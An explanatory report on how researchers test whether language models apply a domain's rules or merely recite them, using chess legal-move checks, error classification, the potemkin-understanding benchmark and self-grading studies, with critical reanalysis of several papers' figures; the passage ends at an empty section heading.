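# Testing Whether an AI Model Understands a Domain or Recites It

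## What these tests try to tell apart

A large language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. That text includes rulebooks, encyclopaedias and game records, so current models can state the rules of chess, name its openings, define a rhyme scheme or explain how to carry digits in addition. A model that can state a rule may not follow it, and researchers have developed several kinds of test to check whether it does. Each test gives a model tasks in a *domain*, a field of activity with rules or regularities that determine which actions or answers are correct. Chess is a common choice because its rules are exact and a program can check every move.

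### A knight that cannot move

After the chess moves 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5 d6 4. d4, a model might correctly name the opening as the Steinitz Defence of the Ruy López and correctly explain that no player may leave their own king under attack, but then recommend that Black's knight on c6 take the pawn on d4. That move breaks the rule the model has just explained, because the knight is blocking an attack by White's bishop on b5 against Black's king on e8.

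The example is hypothetical, but real ones are easy to find. *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, describes a game a reader sent him in which ChatGPT jumped a queen over a knight, even though ChatGPT had explained to Marcus, correctly and in detail, why a queen cannot do that. The 2025 piece also reports a game in which OpenAI's o3 tried to capture with a pawn that was shielding its own king from the enemy queen. Anecdotes like these show that the failure happens, but not how often or why.

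In chess notation, letters a to h name the columns of the board and numbers 1 to 8 name the rows. K, Q, R, B and N stand for king, queen, rook, bishop and knight, so Bb5 moves a bishop to b5. A move with no capital letter is a pawn move. A king is in *check* when an enemy piece attacks it, and its owner must use the next move to move the king, capture the attacker or put a piece in between. A *pinned* piece is the only piece shielding its king from an attacker along a line, and it may move only along that line. Knights never move along a line, so a pinned knight cannot move at all.

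The *state* is the full situation at one moment: which piece stands on which square, whose turn it is, and a few details such as who may still castle. Forsyth–Edwards Notation, or FEN, packs this into one line of text. The position above reads:

`r1bqkbnr/ppp2ppp/2np4/1B2p3/3PP3/5N2/PPP2PPP/RNBQK2R b KQkq - 0 4`

Slashes separate the rows, which run from Black's side to White's. Capital letters are White's pieces, small letters are Black's, and digits show the number of empty squares. The "b" means Black moves next, "KQkq" means both players may still castle on either side, and the dash means no en passant capture (a special pawn move) is possible. The last two numbers are move counters.

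A tester can instead supply only the list of moves, so the model has to work out the state. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) includes a task in which the model must find a checkmate from a game's move list. The model has to apply the rules, track the current board, and use distant parts of the text, since a piece that moved on move 3 may move again on move 20.

A *legal action* is any action that the rules allow in the current state, good or bad. Black has 28 legal actions in the position above. The knight on c6 has five more moves that follow its normal pattern but are illegal only because it is pinned.

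One move earlier, before Black's pawn went to d6, the knight is free to move because the pawn on d7 still blocks the bishop's line. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, gave that earlier position to several models. GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning, moved the knight to d4. This is a long-established reply called Bird's Defence, and a model could produce it without using any rule. *Reciting* means producing a correct answer because the same or a very similar case was in the training data. To test for more than reciting, testers use a *held-out state*, one that was kept out of the training data or is very unlikely to have been there. Pleiss and colleagues made such states by placing pieces at random. In one of them, White was in check, and GPT-5 at the same setting proposed a knight capture that did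 not end the check.

### What counts as understanding here

In this report, a model understands a domain to the extent that it applies the domain's rules correctly throughout, including in cases unlike those in its training.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet separated skill, which is performance at a given task, from generalisation, which is the ability to handle situations that differ from those met before. Developers can raise a system's skill without improving its generalisation, either by building their own knowledge of the task into it or by adding training data until the data cover nearly every situation the task involves. His example is a lookup table that matches each new situation to the nearest stored one. With enough stored situations, it could master any video game, but it would be no better at situations they didn't cover.

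Chollet also divided generalisation into three increasing levels. *Local* generalisation is the ability to handle new cases from a known source, *broad* generalisation the ability to handle a wide category of tasks that the system's makers did not foresee, and *extreme* generalisation the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Unseen positions from ordinary chess games test local generalisation. Random positions and altered rules go beyond that, but how far depends on the developers as well as the model. A random board is not very new to a model trained on a million randomly generated boards. Chollet therefore distinguished tasks that are new to the system from tasks that are new to both the system and its developers.

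Chollet wanted to measure intelligence, which he defined as efficiency in acquiring skills. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the ordinary notion of intelligence reduces to that. The definition of understanding above is more modest and avoids this dispute. But, oddly, an ordinary chess program that lists the legal moves in any position satisfies it perfectly, while on Chollet's account a program that faces no uncertainty does not generalise at all.

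Some philosophers would take that as a reason to reject any purely behavioural definition. Ned Block imagined in 1981 a machine that mimics intelligence by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue for looking inside models to see whether a compact mechanism has replaced a store of memorised facts. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, raise a different worry, taken from Saul Kripke, that no finite record of correct answers picks out one rule. For example, someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 has behaved exactly like someone following "quus", a rule that agrees with addition below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. The tests in this field do not settle these disputes, but they can rule out particular alternatives to "it applies the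 rule" once those alternatives are specified.

### Why an answer might be right

Suppose the model had replied 4...Bd7, a standard move that unpins the knight by blocking the bishop's line to the king. It might be repeating a *memorised answer*, since this exact position and reply appear in many game records. It might be following a *familiar pattern*, since Black often puts a bishop on d7 when White's bishop lands on b5, and doing so also works well in positions that weren't in the model's training data. It might be using a *narrow shortcut*, a regularity that gives right answers on this test but isn't the rule. Or it might be applying the *general rule*, which would give a legal move on any board.

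Shortcuts are the easiest of these to underestimate. In the example position, a player who knew how each piece moves but had never heard of pins could choose at random and still make a legal move 28 times out of 33, or 85% of the time. Shortcuts work even better in some other games. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* describes a model that predicted valid moves in Connect 4 nearly every time without understanding any of the rules. This is less surprising given that any column with space left is a valid move. In chess, *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) found that models trained on game records had a strong bias towards sequences 150 moves long, which is unrelated to whether a move is legal.

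Language tests have the same problem. In *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*, the science journalist Ananya describes a test that asks which of two things a pronoun refers to. If a tree falls through a roof and "it" needs to be repaired, "it" is the roof, but a model can choose the roof simply because texts mention repaired roofs more often than repaired trees. When Yanai Elazar and colleagues turned the sentences into nonsense, the model RoBERTa still chose the "right" answer at least 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

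A model may use more than one of these routes. Beckmann and Queloz stress that crude heuristics and more principled mechanisms coexist in the same network, so a model may recite in the opening and do something closer to applying rules later.

### Why an answer might be wrong

The simplest explanation for an illegal move is that the model doesn't know the rule. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) deliberately created this situation by training a small chess model without ever scoring its responses to being in check. When in check, the model put 48% of its probability on moves that ignored the check. Once training included these responses, the share fell to 14% within eight steps. This quick drop suggests that the model had already learned most of what it needed, such as how pieces attack.

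Far more often, the model can state the rule but doesn't apply it (*rule not applied*). *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) gives a clear example from poker. The agent restated its instruction to raise whenever its chance of winning exceeded the price of staying in by more than 0.05. Its chance of winning was 0.42 and the price was 0.167, but it declined to raise, saying the hand was of "marginal strength". Of 218 such misapplications, 99.5% were too cautious. Other writers call the general pattern "comprehension without competence" or the "knowing-doing gap".

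Newer models can also answer questions about a rule correctly and then fail to apply it. In *ICLWorld*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) taught agents made-up rules for computer and robot tasks, and quizzed them on each rule before they acted. GPT-6 Astra answered 97.3% of the questions about computer tasks correctly but completed 57.7% of the matching runs. For robot tasks, the figures were 98.0% and 19.6%. These gaps overstate the failure to apply rules, because the quiz was multiple choice and a robot run can also fail for other reasons, such as the gripper slipping.

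With *state lost*, the model applies the right rule to an incorrect board position. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions games in which pieces appear and disappear between moves. In 2024, the programmer Simon Willison reported on experiments by the blogger Dynomight in which GPT-4o played much better when it repeated all the earlier moves before choosing the next. Repeating the moves adds no knowledge of the rules, so the improvement suggests that the model had trouble keeping track of the board.

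The remaining two explanations concern the test as much as the model. A *format error* is an answer that nobody can read as an action. *Too little room to reason* means the model ran out of permitted text or had to answer before working anything out. The two often occur together. Pleiss and colleagues capped Claude Opus 4.6 at 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and its answer hit the cap on 200 of 500 random positions. They counted cut-off answers that gave no legal move as illegal moves, which is defensible because the instructions required a short reply. Excluding the cut-off answers lowers the illegal-move rate on those positions from 72.0% to 54.3%.

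Different tests separate different pairs of explanations:

| Explanations to separate | Test | Telling result |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised answer or familiar pattern | Compare unseen states that resemble common ones with unseen states that do not | Patterns still help where there is a resemblance |
| Memorised answer or general rule | Novel-state probe: held-out states, same rules | Reciting fails; the rule carries over |
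| Familiar pattern or general rule | Counterfactual task: one rule or convention changed | Habit gives the old answer |
| Narrow shortcut or general rule | States where the shortcut and the rule disagree, such as pins | Errors pile up in those states |
| Rule not known or rule not applied | Ask for the rule separately; vary the prompt | A correct statement, or legal play under another prompt |
| Rule not applied or state lost | Supply the full state instead of the move list | Errors disappear if the state was the problem |
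| Rule not applied or too little room to reason | Raise the reasoning budget, the amount of text allowed before answering | Errors shrink if room was the problem |
| Format error or illegal action | Record unreadable answers separately | The two rates come apart |

Varying the prompt deserves more attention than it usually gets. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* found that the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT could no longer produce a legal move by move 8 without a specialised prompt, but showed careful knowledge of the rules with one. A tester who tried only an ordinary prompt might have concluded that the model didn't know the rules.

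### The tester's choices, in order

The tester first decides what to ask for. A single chess move shows little about whether a model understands pins unless the model happens to move the pinned piece, but listing every legal move requires it to account for the pin. Asking for the best move tests judgement as well as the rules, so a wrong answer may still be legal. Intermediate steps are also informative, because a model can get the right answer without them being correct. Ananya describes multiplication tests in which models reached the right product through wrong steps.

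A program can check whether a chess move is legal. It can also sort the errors, separating moves that ignore an existing check from those that put the king on an attacked square. In domains where a program can't easily check answers, testers often use another language model as judge, but the judge's own mistakes then affect the results. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) used such a judge to decide whether models had misread formal rules or failed to carry them out.

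The states used in a test determine which rival explanations it can exclude. Common openings exclude almost none. Held-out states test whether the model is relying on memory, and altered rules test whether it is relying on habit. For example, 27 + 62 is 100 in base nine, so a model that answers 89 has fallen back on base ten. Ananya reports that GPT-4 beat chance on sums like this but did far better in ordinary arithmetic.

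The tester has to interpret any gap in performance between two sets of states with care, because familiarity is seldom the only difference between them. In Pleiss and colleagues' chess positions, the player to move was in check in 54.0% of the random positions and 0.4% of the opening positions, so part of any drop on the random positions may come from checks being hard to answer.

The last question is whom to compare the model with. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) has 100 new positions, each with one best move. Five players each attempted 20 of them. A player rated 2265 solved 50%, while a player rated 2035 solved 75%. With samples this small, a model could look better or worse than people depending on which players took the test.

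## Testing whether a model can use the concepts it can define

The simplest way to separate stating a rule from applying it is to ask a model to define a concept and then give it tasks that use the concept. In *classification*, the model decides whether a given case is an example. In *generation*, it produces its own example, and in *editing*, it changes a case so that it becomes an example or stops being one. With the pinned knight on c6, a tester could ask what a pin is, show the board and ask whether the knight is pinned, ask for a new position with a pin, and ask for one change that would free the knight, such as putting Black's pawn back on d7.

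The tester counts a failure to use a concept only when the model defined it correctly, because a model that also gets the definition wrong may just not know the concept. Legal-move tests can reveal the same gap in games, but define-then-use tests also work in domains that have no moves, such as poetry.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of this kind built around 32 concepts. The title refers to Potemkin villages, sham settlements supposedly built with nothing behind their fine fronts.

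### Why exams work for people

Teachers use exams to judge how well a student understands a whole subject, even though an exam covers a tiny fraction of the possible questions. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this works because people misunderstand a concept in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single question can expose the mistake.

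The formal version starts with the set *X* of all texts relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and examples. An *interpretation* is a function *f* that gives each text a 1 if it is a valid use of the concept and a 0 if it isn't. There is one correct interpretation, *f\**, and *F<sub>h</sub>* is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A *keystone set* *S* is a minimal set of texts such that any *f* in *F<sub>h</sub>* that agrees with *f\** on everything in *S* must be *f\**. A person who judges every text in *S* correctly therefore has no misconception about the concept.

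Suppose people hold only three views of what a haiku is: three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables (correct), three lines of 5, 8 and 5, or any three-line poem. If we show them a 5-8-5 poem and ask whether it is a haiku, only people with the correct view will answer no, so this one question is a keystone set. A model that accepts any three-line poem with 17 syllables would also pass, because the 5-8-5 poem has 18, but it would wrongly accept a 6-6-5 poem. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, meaning that the model's *f* agrees with *f\** on the keystone set but differs elsewhere. Each text on which the two differ, such as the 6-6-5 poem, is a *potemkin*.

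Developers often test models on questions written for people, such as school-leaving and medical exams. The paper argues that these exams are valid for models too if *F<sub>l</sub>*, the set of interpretations a language model might hold, is the same as *F<sub>h</sub>*. Its abstract goes further and claims that they are valid *only* if models misunderstand in ways that mirror human misunderstandings, which doesn't follow. An exam would still work on a model with inhuman misconceptions if its questions happened to catch them. But there is little reason to expect this, since examiners choose questions to catch the mistakes that students make.

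The argument still allows exam scores to be used to predict performance on more questions from the same source. A model that gets 95% on one random sample of those questions should get about 95% on another. The extra assumption is needed to conclude that the model can also do everything else a person with that score could do.

The weak point is *F<sub>h</sub>*, because Mancoridis and colleagues don't list the misunderstandings that people have. They use a correct definition as the keystone because "we have faith" in people who can define a haiku clearly. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) gives some support for this: asking for an explanation is a quicker and easier way to judge whether someone will be reliably competent than collecting a record of past performance. But it pairs the explanation with two other probes, a counterfactual and an especially hard case, and a bare definition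 includes neither. In Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), Keyon Vafa, who co-wrote the potemkin paper, says there is "definitely no consensus" on what understanding would even mean for a model.

### The rhyme scheme and the 32 concepts

In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, was asked what an ABAB rhyming scheme is. It correctly answered that the first and third lines rhyme, and so do the second and fourth. It was then asked to fill in the missing word in a poem so that the poem followed the scheme: "Wondrous winter calls out / Shivering under the frost / Lies a lonely cat ...". The word had to rhyme with "out", as "about" does, but GPT-4o wrote "soft". When asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly answered no.

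GPT-4o could give the definition and tell that the two words don't rhyme, but it used neither when it filled the gap. "Soft" sounds rather like "frost" and "lost", the words on either side, so GPT-4o may have followed a familiar pattern instead of the rule, though this is a guess that one example can't confirm.

Of the 32 concepts, 12 are literary techniques (haiku, slant rhyme, Shakespearean sonnet), 9 come from game theory (zero-sum game, best response) and 11 are psychological biases (sunk cost fallacy, spotlight effect). Seven models each defined all 32. The authors marked the 224 definitions themselves and judged 211 (94.2%) correct.

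The examples that models had to classify came from different sources in each domain. For literary techniques, the researchers wrote some examples and took others from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended, which makes reciting unlikely. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples. For the biases, the researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Psychologists hired online decided whether each post showed a given bias. Replies that didn't follow the requested answer format weren't counted, so format errors do not inflate the classification results.

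The generation tasks added constraints, so a model might have to illustrate a literary technique with a passage about friendship that uses dialogue and contains the word "gravity". In the editing tasks, it might have to fill a gap in a haiku or change a game so that it no longer fits the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues report some stark failures. Mistral-Instruct, a model outside the main seven, offered "glow" and "leather" as a slant rhyme, a pair of words that almost rhyme. Asked to complete "___ man" as a five-syllable line, GPT-4o answered "Old". Asked to add a line showing the sunk cost fallacy, which is carrying on with something because of what one has already put into it, Qwen2-VL proposed a writer who doesn't want to waste any more time arguing, which is the opposite.

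### How the score works

The *potemkin rate* is the share of questions about applying concepts that a model gets wrong, counting only concepts it defined correctly. For two-way questions, the rate is twice that share. Suppose a model defines 30 of the 32 concepts correctly and answers ten yes-or-no classification questions on each concept. The tester discards the 20 answers about the two incorrectly defined concepts, which leaves 300. If 84 of those are wrong, the error rate is 84/300, or 28%, and the potemkin rate is 0.56. If the model also generates one example for each of the 30 concepts and 12 are wrong, the potemkin rate for that task is 12/30, or 0.40, with no doubling.

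Doubling the error rate estimates the share of questions on which the model guessed. Suppose a model can correctly answer a share *k* of the questions and guesses at random between two answers on the rest. Half its guesses will be right, so its error rate is (1 − *k*)/2, and doubling gives 1 − *k*, the share it guessed. A score of 0 then means no errors, and a score of 1 means performance no better than chance. This interpretation fails if the errors don't come from guessing, as when a model confidently applies a slightly wrong rule.

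The table gives the results from Mancoridis and colleagues, with the classification column both as published and halved back to the plain error rate.

| Model | Classification, published | Classification, plain errors | Generation errors | Editing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Claude-3.5 | 0.49 | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
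| Gemini-2.0 | 0.54 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| Overall | 0.55 | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

The conference version of the paper lists an overall classification rate of 0.44, but its seven rows average 0.55, the figure in the preprint.

Doubling makes the numbers look worse. A reader who sees 0.55 will probably imagine a model that is wrong more often than right, when it was right 72.5% of the time. But only the classification rates were doubled, so halving the whole table would understate the failures in generation and editing. If anything, the editing rates could use their own correction, since almost any careless change to a haiku will stop it being one.

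### How much of the gap is about concepts

The results by domain suggest that these rates reflect several things, including doubtful labels. On the biases, Claude-3.5 made no errors in generation or editing, yet its published classification rate was 0.62, meaning that it disagreed 31% of the time with labels set by a majority of three psychologists. A model that can write faultless examples of a bias is unlikely to be so bad at recognising one, so a more likely explanation is that people can often disagree about whether a stranger's Reddit post shows "naive cynicism". If one label in ten were wrong, a perfect model would have an error rate of 10% and a published rate of 0.20.

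The constraints in the game theory tasks are a problem. Some tasks required a game whose equilibrium had players choosing an action with a specified probability, which takes calculation as well as a grasp of the concept. For symmetric games, in which the players' positions are interchangeable, the prompt could require every number in the payoff table to be unique across both players' payoffs. This looks impossible, because every payoff available to one player in a symmetric game is also available to the other, so each number must appear at least twice. The automatic checker may have applied this constraint more loosely, and the constraint affects one of the nine concepts.

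The generation samples are also small, with one response per model per concept. Gemini-2.0 failed every game theory generation task, and the paper's table lists a standard error of zero for this result. But there were at most nine tasks, and a model with a true failure rate of 72% would fail all nine about one time in twenty. The overall generation figures don't rank the models reliably either. Claude-3.5 and GPT-4o differ by 15 percentage points, and the standard error of that difference is about 12 points.

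None of this explains "glow" and "leather", but it does mean that a tester measuring concept use should drop the extra constraints, or at least score them separately, and have several people classify the same cases to see how often they agree.

### People who define what they cannot apply

Students often memorise definitions for exams and then can't use them, so a correct definition may not be enough to show that a person understands a concept either. A model that can define a concept but not apply it may be making a mistake that people also make.

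Mancoridis and colleagues partly accept this. They note that nobody would credit a student who recites the quadratic formula with understanding it until the student has used it a few times. So they simulated a harder keystone, in which a model had to give the correct definition and also answer *k* classification questions correctly. They counted the concept as understood if the model then answered ten more correctly. The share of concepts understood rose from 0.19 with no extra questions to 0.40 with four. They call the improvement modest, but ten correct answers in a row is a strict standard. A model that was right 91% of the time on each question, independently, would meet it only 39% of the time. The low figures are therefore weaker evidence about the value of a longer keystone than they seem.

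Their other reply is that people who understood the concepts would not make the mistakes in their examples. This is convincing for the haiku and the slant rhyme, but they selected those examples to make the point. The paper has no human baseline on the 32 concepts. Its results show that these models often failed to use concepts they could define, but they don't establish the stronger claim that the exam argument depends on, that no person would produce the same overall pattern of failures. Testing that claim would require giving people the same definitions and tasks under matching conditions.

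### Asking a model to judge its own answers

Marking haiku by hand is slow, so the paper also has two procedures in which the model does the checking.

The *incoherence* test asks a model for an example or non-example of a concept, then asks in a separate query whether what it produced is an example. A model contradicts itself if it offers "time" and "mine" as a slant rhyme and then denies that they are one. Nine models each produced five examples and five non-examples of every concept, 2,880 in all. The test distinguishes models whose idea of a concept is mistaken but consistent from those whose idea changes between writing and judging, because only the consistent ones get a perfect score of 0. For instance, a model that always treated 5-8-5 as the pattern for a haiku would write bad haiku, approve of them, and score 0.

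Contradictions of this kind also don't fit the formal framework, which gives each model a single interpretation *f*. No single function describes a model that accepts "soft" when completing a poem and rejects it when asked about the rhyme.

The other procedure starts from a question in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. If the model answers correctly, it writes five related questions, answers them, and grades each answer in a new query. It also writes and grades a subtly wrong version of each answer, because otherwise a model that approved everything would get a perfect score. The procedure counts every grade that differs from the expected one. In one example, the model wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, then graded that answer as wrong.

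According to the paper, this procedure gives a lower bound on the true rate of failure. It counts a failure whenever the model rejects its own answer, because either the answer was wrong or, as with the cousins, the answer was right and the judgment was wrong. But it misses cases where the model gives a wrong answer and then approves it, failing twice. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 70 correctly and 30 wrongly, then rejects 10 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones. The procedure finds 22 failures, but the model made a mistake on 40 questions, because it also approved 18 wrong answers.

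The paper also doubles the disagreement rate, but the doubled rate is not a lower bound on the share of questions with a mistake. In the example, it would be 44%, above the true 40%. The argument supports using the undoubled rate, which averaged 31%, as the lower bound, rather than the published 62%.

Even the plain rate is a lower bound only if every disagreement reflects a misunderstanding of the concept. The grading prompt told the model to accept an answer only if everything in it, including the reasoning, was correct, so a strict judge could reject a right answer because of a clumsy explanation. And when the model was supposed to write a subtly wrong answer but wrote a correct one, the judge's correct approval still counted as a disagreement.

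| Model | Disagreed with its own examples | Disagreed with the expected grade |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 9% | 41% |
| Claude-3.5 | 31% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 23% |
| o1-mini | 8% | 33% |
| o3-mini | 1% | 33% |
| Gemini-2.0 | 5% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% | 25% |
| Qwen2-VL | 6% | 41% |

These figures are half of those Mancoridis and colleagues reported. The two columns rank the models very differently. Of the nine models, Claude-3.5 was second worst at agreeing with its own examples but best on the other measure, so a tester shouldn't treat either column as a general score for understanding.

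Low incoherence can also hide mistakes. Gemini-2.0 got every constrained game wrong, but it disagreed with its own unconstrained games only 8% of the time. Either the constraints caused most of the failures or Gemini-2.0 failed to detect mistakes in its unconstrained games. Someone other than the model has to check the unconstrained games to find out which.

### Newer models

The models in the main experiment date from 2024 and early 2025, and only DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, one trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. It had the lowest plain classification error rate of the seven in game theory, at 9%, but did worse than DeepSeek-V3 at editing. Of the three reasoning models among the nine, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 contradicted their own examples least often of all, but o1-mini did so more often than three of the non-reasoning models. None of the reasoning models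 did best at grading answers to new questions.

There seems to be no published rerun of the benchmark on models from 2026, so its rates shouldn't be quoted as facts about current models. Other work from 2026 suggests that the gap between defining a concept and using it depends heavily on the rule. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) tested 16 models that handle both images and text on learning a concept from one example and a few non-examples. The models had little trouble applying a simple rule, but most struggled to work it out themselves. When given the rule, all but one scored at least 0.98. When they had to infer it from correct written descriptions, ten scored between 0.46 and 0.69.

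Results from scientific calculation are less reassuring. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) includes trap tasks, in which the standard method for a problem doesn't apply. Models solved 42% of the traps that required noticing that an approximation was no longer valid. In the clearest of these, seven of nine model configurations returned exactly the wrong number that the testers had predicted from the invalid approximation. Models also defined a quantity correctly and then misused it. In some of their code, the comments or definitions correctly identified a quantity as the average over a layer, but the calculation treated it as a flow through the surface. Turning on reasoning reduced the problem for every underlying model but didn't remove it. Liu and colleagues measured a similar gap in GPT-6 Astra between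 answering questions about made-up rules and completing tasks with them, though the reservations already given about that comparison apply.

### Models that write what they cannot judge

Earlier work found a gap in the opposite direction. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West et al., 2023) proposed that models learn to produce expert-looking work without the understanding a person would need to produce it. Its hypothesis is that when a person and a model generate equally well on a task, the person will do better on tests of understanding by more than a set margin.

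"The Generative AI Paradox" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in two ways. In one, called *selective* evaluation, a model wrote its own response to a task and, separately, chose the right response from a list. On 10 of 13 language datasets, at least one of the two models beat people at writing but lost to them at choosing, and on 7 both models did. Accuracy at choosing depended heavily on the wrong options. GPT-4 picked the right summary of a news article every time when the alternatives were plainly off-topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

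In *interrogative* evaluation, a model answered questions about text it had just written. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spend years "sketching designs" for a house, then claimed that the story mentioned only one design. People answered such questions about the models' text more accurately than the models did. However, West and colleagues assumed that people would understand their own writing with near-perfect accuracy, and didn't measure it. Their image experiments are weaker evidence for the paradox because one system drew the pictures and different systems interpreted them, so a gap between them doesn't show that any one system makes what it can't understand.

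The evidence was already mixed in 2023. West and colleagues cite work by Madaan and others in which models successfully criticised and improved their own output. The 2025 incoherence test can serve as a partial follow-up, because it also has a model judge its own writing. GPT-4o contradicted itself on 32% of its examples, and o3-mini on 1%. This kind of self-contradiction had therefore almost disappeared in some reasoning models, at least on short examples of well-known concepts.

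Judging a definition is still not reliably easier for a model than writing one, and more reasoning doesn't always help. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) gave models definitions that had been deliberately made wrong. No model caught the error in 69 of them. In another 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a bad definition that at least one non-reasoning model rejected. One altered definition described a standby component that takes over after a failure, but left out that the failure had to be in the primary component. Sometimes a reasoning model noted the flaw in its reasoning and then accepted the definition anyway. A tester who asks only for a definition would miss this, because a model can write the standard definition correctly and still approve a version that lacks an essential condition.

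## Checking whether a model's actions obey the rules

Because a program can check chess moves, a tester can try a model on hundreds of positions and measure its *legal-move rate*, the share of its proposed moves that the rules allow. The tester gives the model a position or a list of earlier moves, asks for one move, and checks the move in its reply with software such as the Python library python-chess. The program then sorts failures by type, because moving a knight like a rook shows a different problem from overlooking a pin.

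### Sorting the failures

The table shows seven possible replies to the earlier position where White's bishop on b5 pins Black's knight on c6. The moves are in UCI, a notation for chess programs that gives a piece's starting square and then its destination, so c6d4 moves the knight from c6 to d4.

| Reply | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Black should fight for the centre" | Format error | There is no move to check |
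| d7d5 | No piece to move | The pawn has already left d7 |
| c6h7 | Unreachable square | No piece of any kind can go from c6 to h7 |
| c6c5 | Impossible for this piece | A knight can't move straight ahead |
| f8b4 | Blocked path | Black's own pawn on d6 is in the bishop's way |
| c6d4 | King left in check | The knight was shielding the king |
| c8d7 | Legal | The bishop moves along a clear diagonal and the king is safe |

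A move can break several rules at once, so the program runs the checks in this order and records the first one that fails. Castling, promotion and en passant need their own checks.

UCI notation makes the sorting easier because it includes the starting square. In ordinary notation, "Nc5" gives only the piece type and the destination. Black has two knights, neither of which can reach c5, so the program can't tell which one the model meant to move. The UCI move "c6c5" identifies the knight on c6.

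The number of format errors depends partly on how the program reads replies. A strict program that accepts only a bare move would reject "I'd play c8d7". A lenient one that takes the first move it finds would misread "c6d4 fails because of the pin, so c8d7". Asking the model to put its final move on a separate line avoids both problems. Counting unreadable replies as illegal can change the legal-move rate, as with Claude Opus 4.6's cut-off answers, so the tester should report the rate both with and without them.

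### Where the error classes come from

The method goes back to *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), by Shubham Toshniwal, Sam Wiseman and colleagues. They trained small models from scratch on 15,000, 50,000 or 200,000 chess games, written only as lists of moves. To test each model, they gave it the start of an unseen game, followed by the square of one piece. They took the square the model rated most likely to come next as the piece's destination.

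For example, after 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. d4 h6, a model given "f1" has to output the square that White's bishop moves to. The legal squares are e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6. An answer of g1 would suggest that the model isn't tracking which piece is on f1, because a bishop can't move sideways. If it answered g2, that would suggest it isn't tracking White's pawn on that square.

An earlier study, *Navigating Human Language Models with Synthetic Agents* (Feldman and Bucchiarone, 2020), trained GPT-2 on written descriptions of about 23,000 chess games and used a program to compare 156,316 of the model's moves with the way each piece moves. Only 0.32% were wrong, and queen moves had the highest error rate, at 2.04%. But the model wrote short fragments of game descriptions rather than playing whole games, so there was no board position to check for blocked paths or exposed kings.

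Toshniwal and colleagues did have a board for every answer. They divided the illegal moves into four classes: *unreachable*, *syntax* (impossible for this piece), *path obstruction* and *pseudo legal* (leaving the king in check). They chose the piece, so they didn't need a class for moves with no piece to move. The table gives the errors in 1,000 answers about the piece that moved next in the real game. It omits the *unreachable* class, which had fewer than five errors for each model.

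| Training games | Impossible for this piece | Blocked path | King left in check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 168 | 48 | 40 |
| 50,000 | 16 | 30 | 25 |
| 200,000 | 1 | 10 | 12 |

With more training data, the models almost stopped confusing one piece with another, but they improved more slowly on errors that involve other pieces. This makes sense because checking whether a path is clear or a king is safe requires knowing where several pieces are, and the models had to work out each position from the move list.

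A blocked-path error is still ambiguous, because the model may have lost track of the piece in the way or may not apply the rule that the path has to be clear. Giving the model the full board helps distinguish these two explanations.

An average can also hide a serious weakness in rare situations. When Toshniwal and colleagues asked about a random movable piece instead of the one that moved in the real game, the model with the most training data gave an illegal answer 8.1% of the time. But when the king was in check and the chosen piece was not the king, 16 of 33 answers left the king in check. A tester checking one rule therefore needs enough positions where that rule matters, and should report those results separately.

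### Asking for one move or all of them

Toshniwal and colleagues also tested whether the models could identify every legal destination for a piece. For a piece with five legal destinations, they took the model's five highest-ranked squares and counted how many were legal. The model trained on 200,000 games scored 85.6% on this measure, while its top-ranked square was legal 97.7% of the time.

The model may still have known the rules as well as its top answers suggested. It learned from real games, in which players seldom make pointless moves, so it could rate a legal but pointless move as very unlikely. A tester can reduce this problem with a chat model by asking for all the legal moves, good or bad.

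A model's list of moves needs one score for the share of listed moves that are legal and another for the share of all legal moves that it includes. In the pinned-knight position, a model that doesn't account for the pin might list all 28 legal moves plus the knight's five illegal ones, so only 85% of its list is legal. Another model might list only 20 moves, all of them legal, and miss 29% of the legal moves.

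### Testing single positions or whole games

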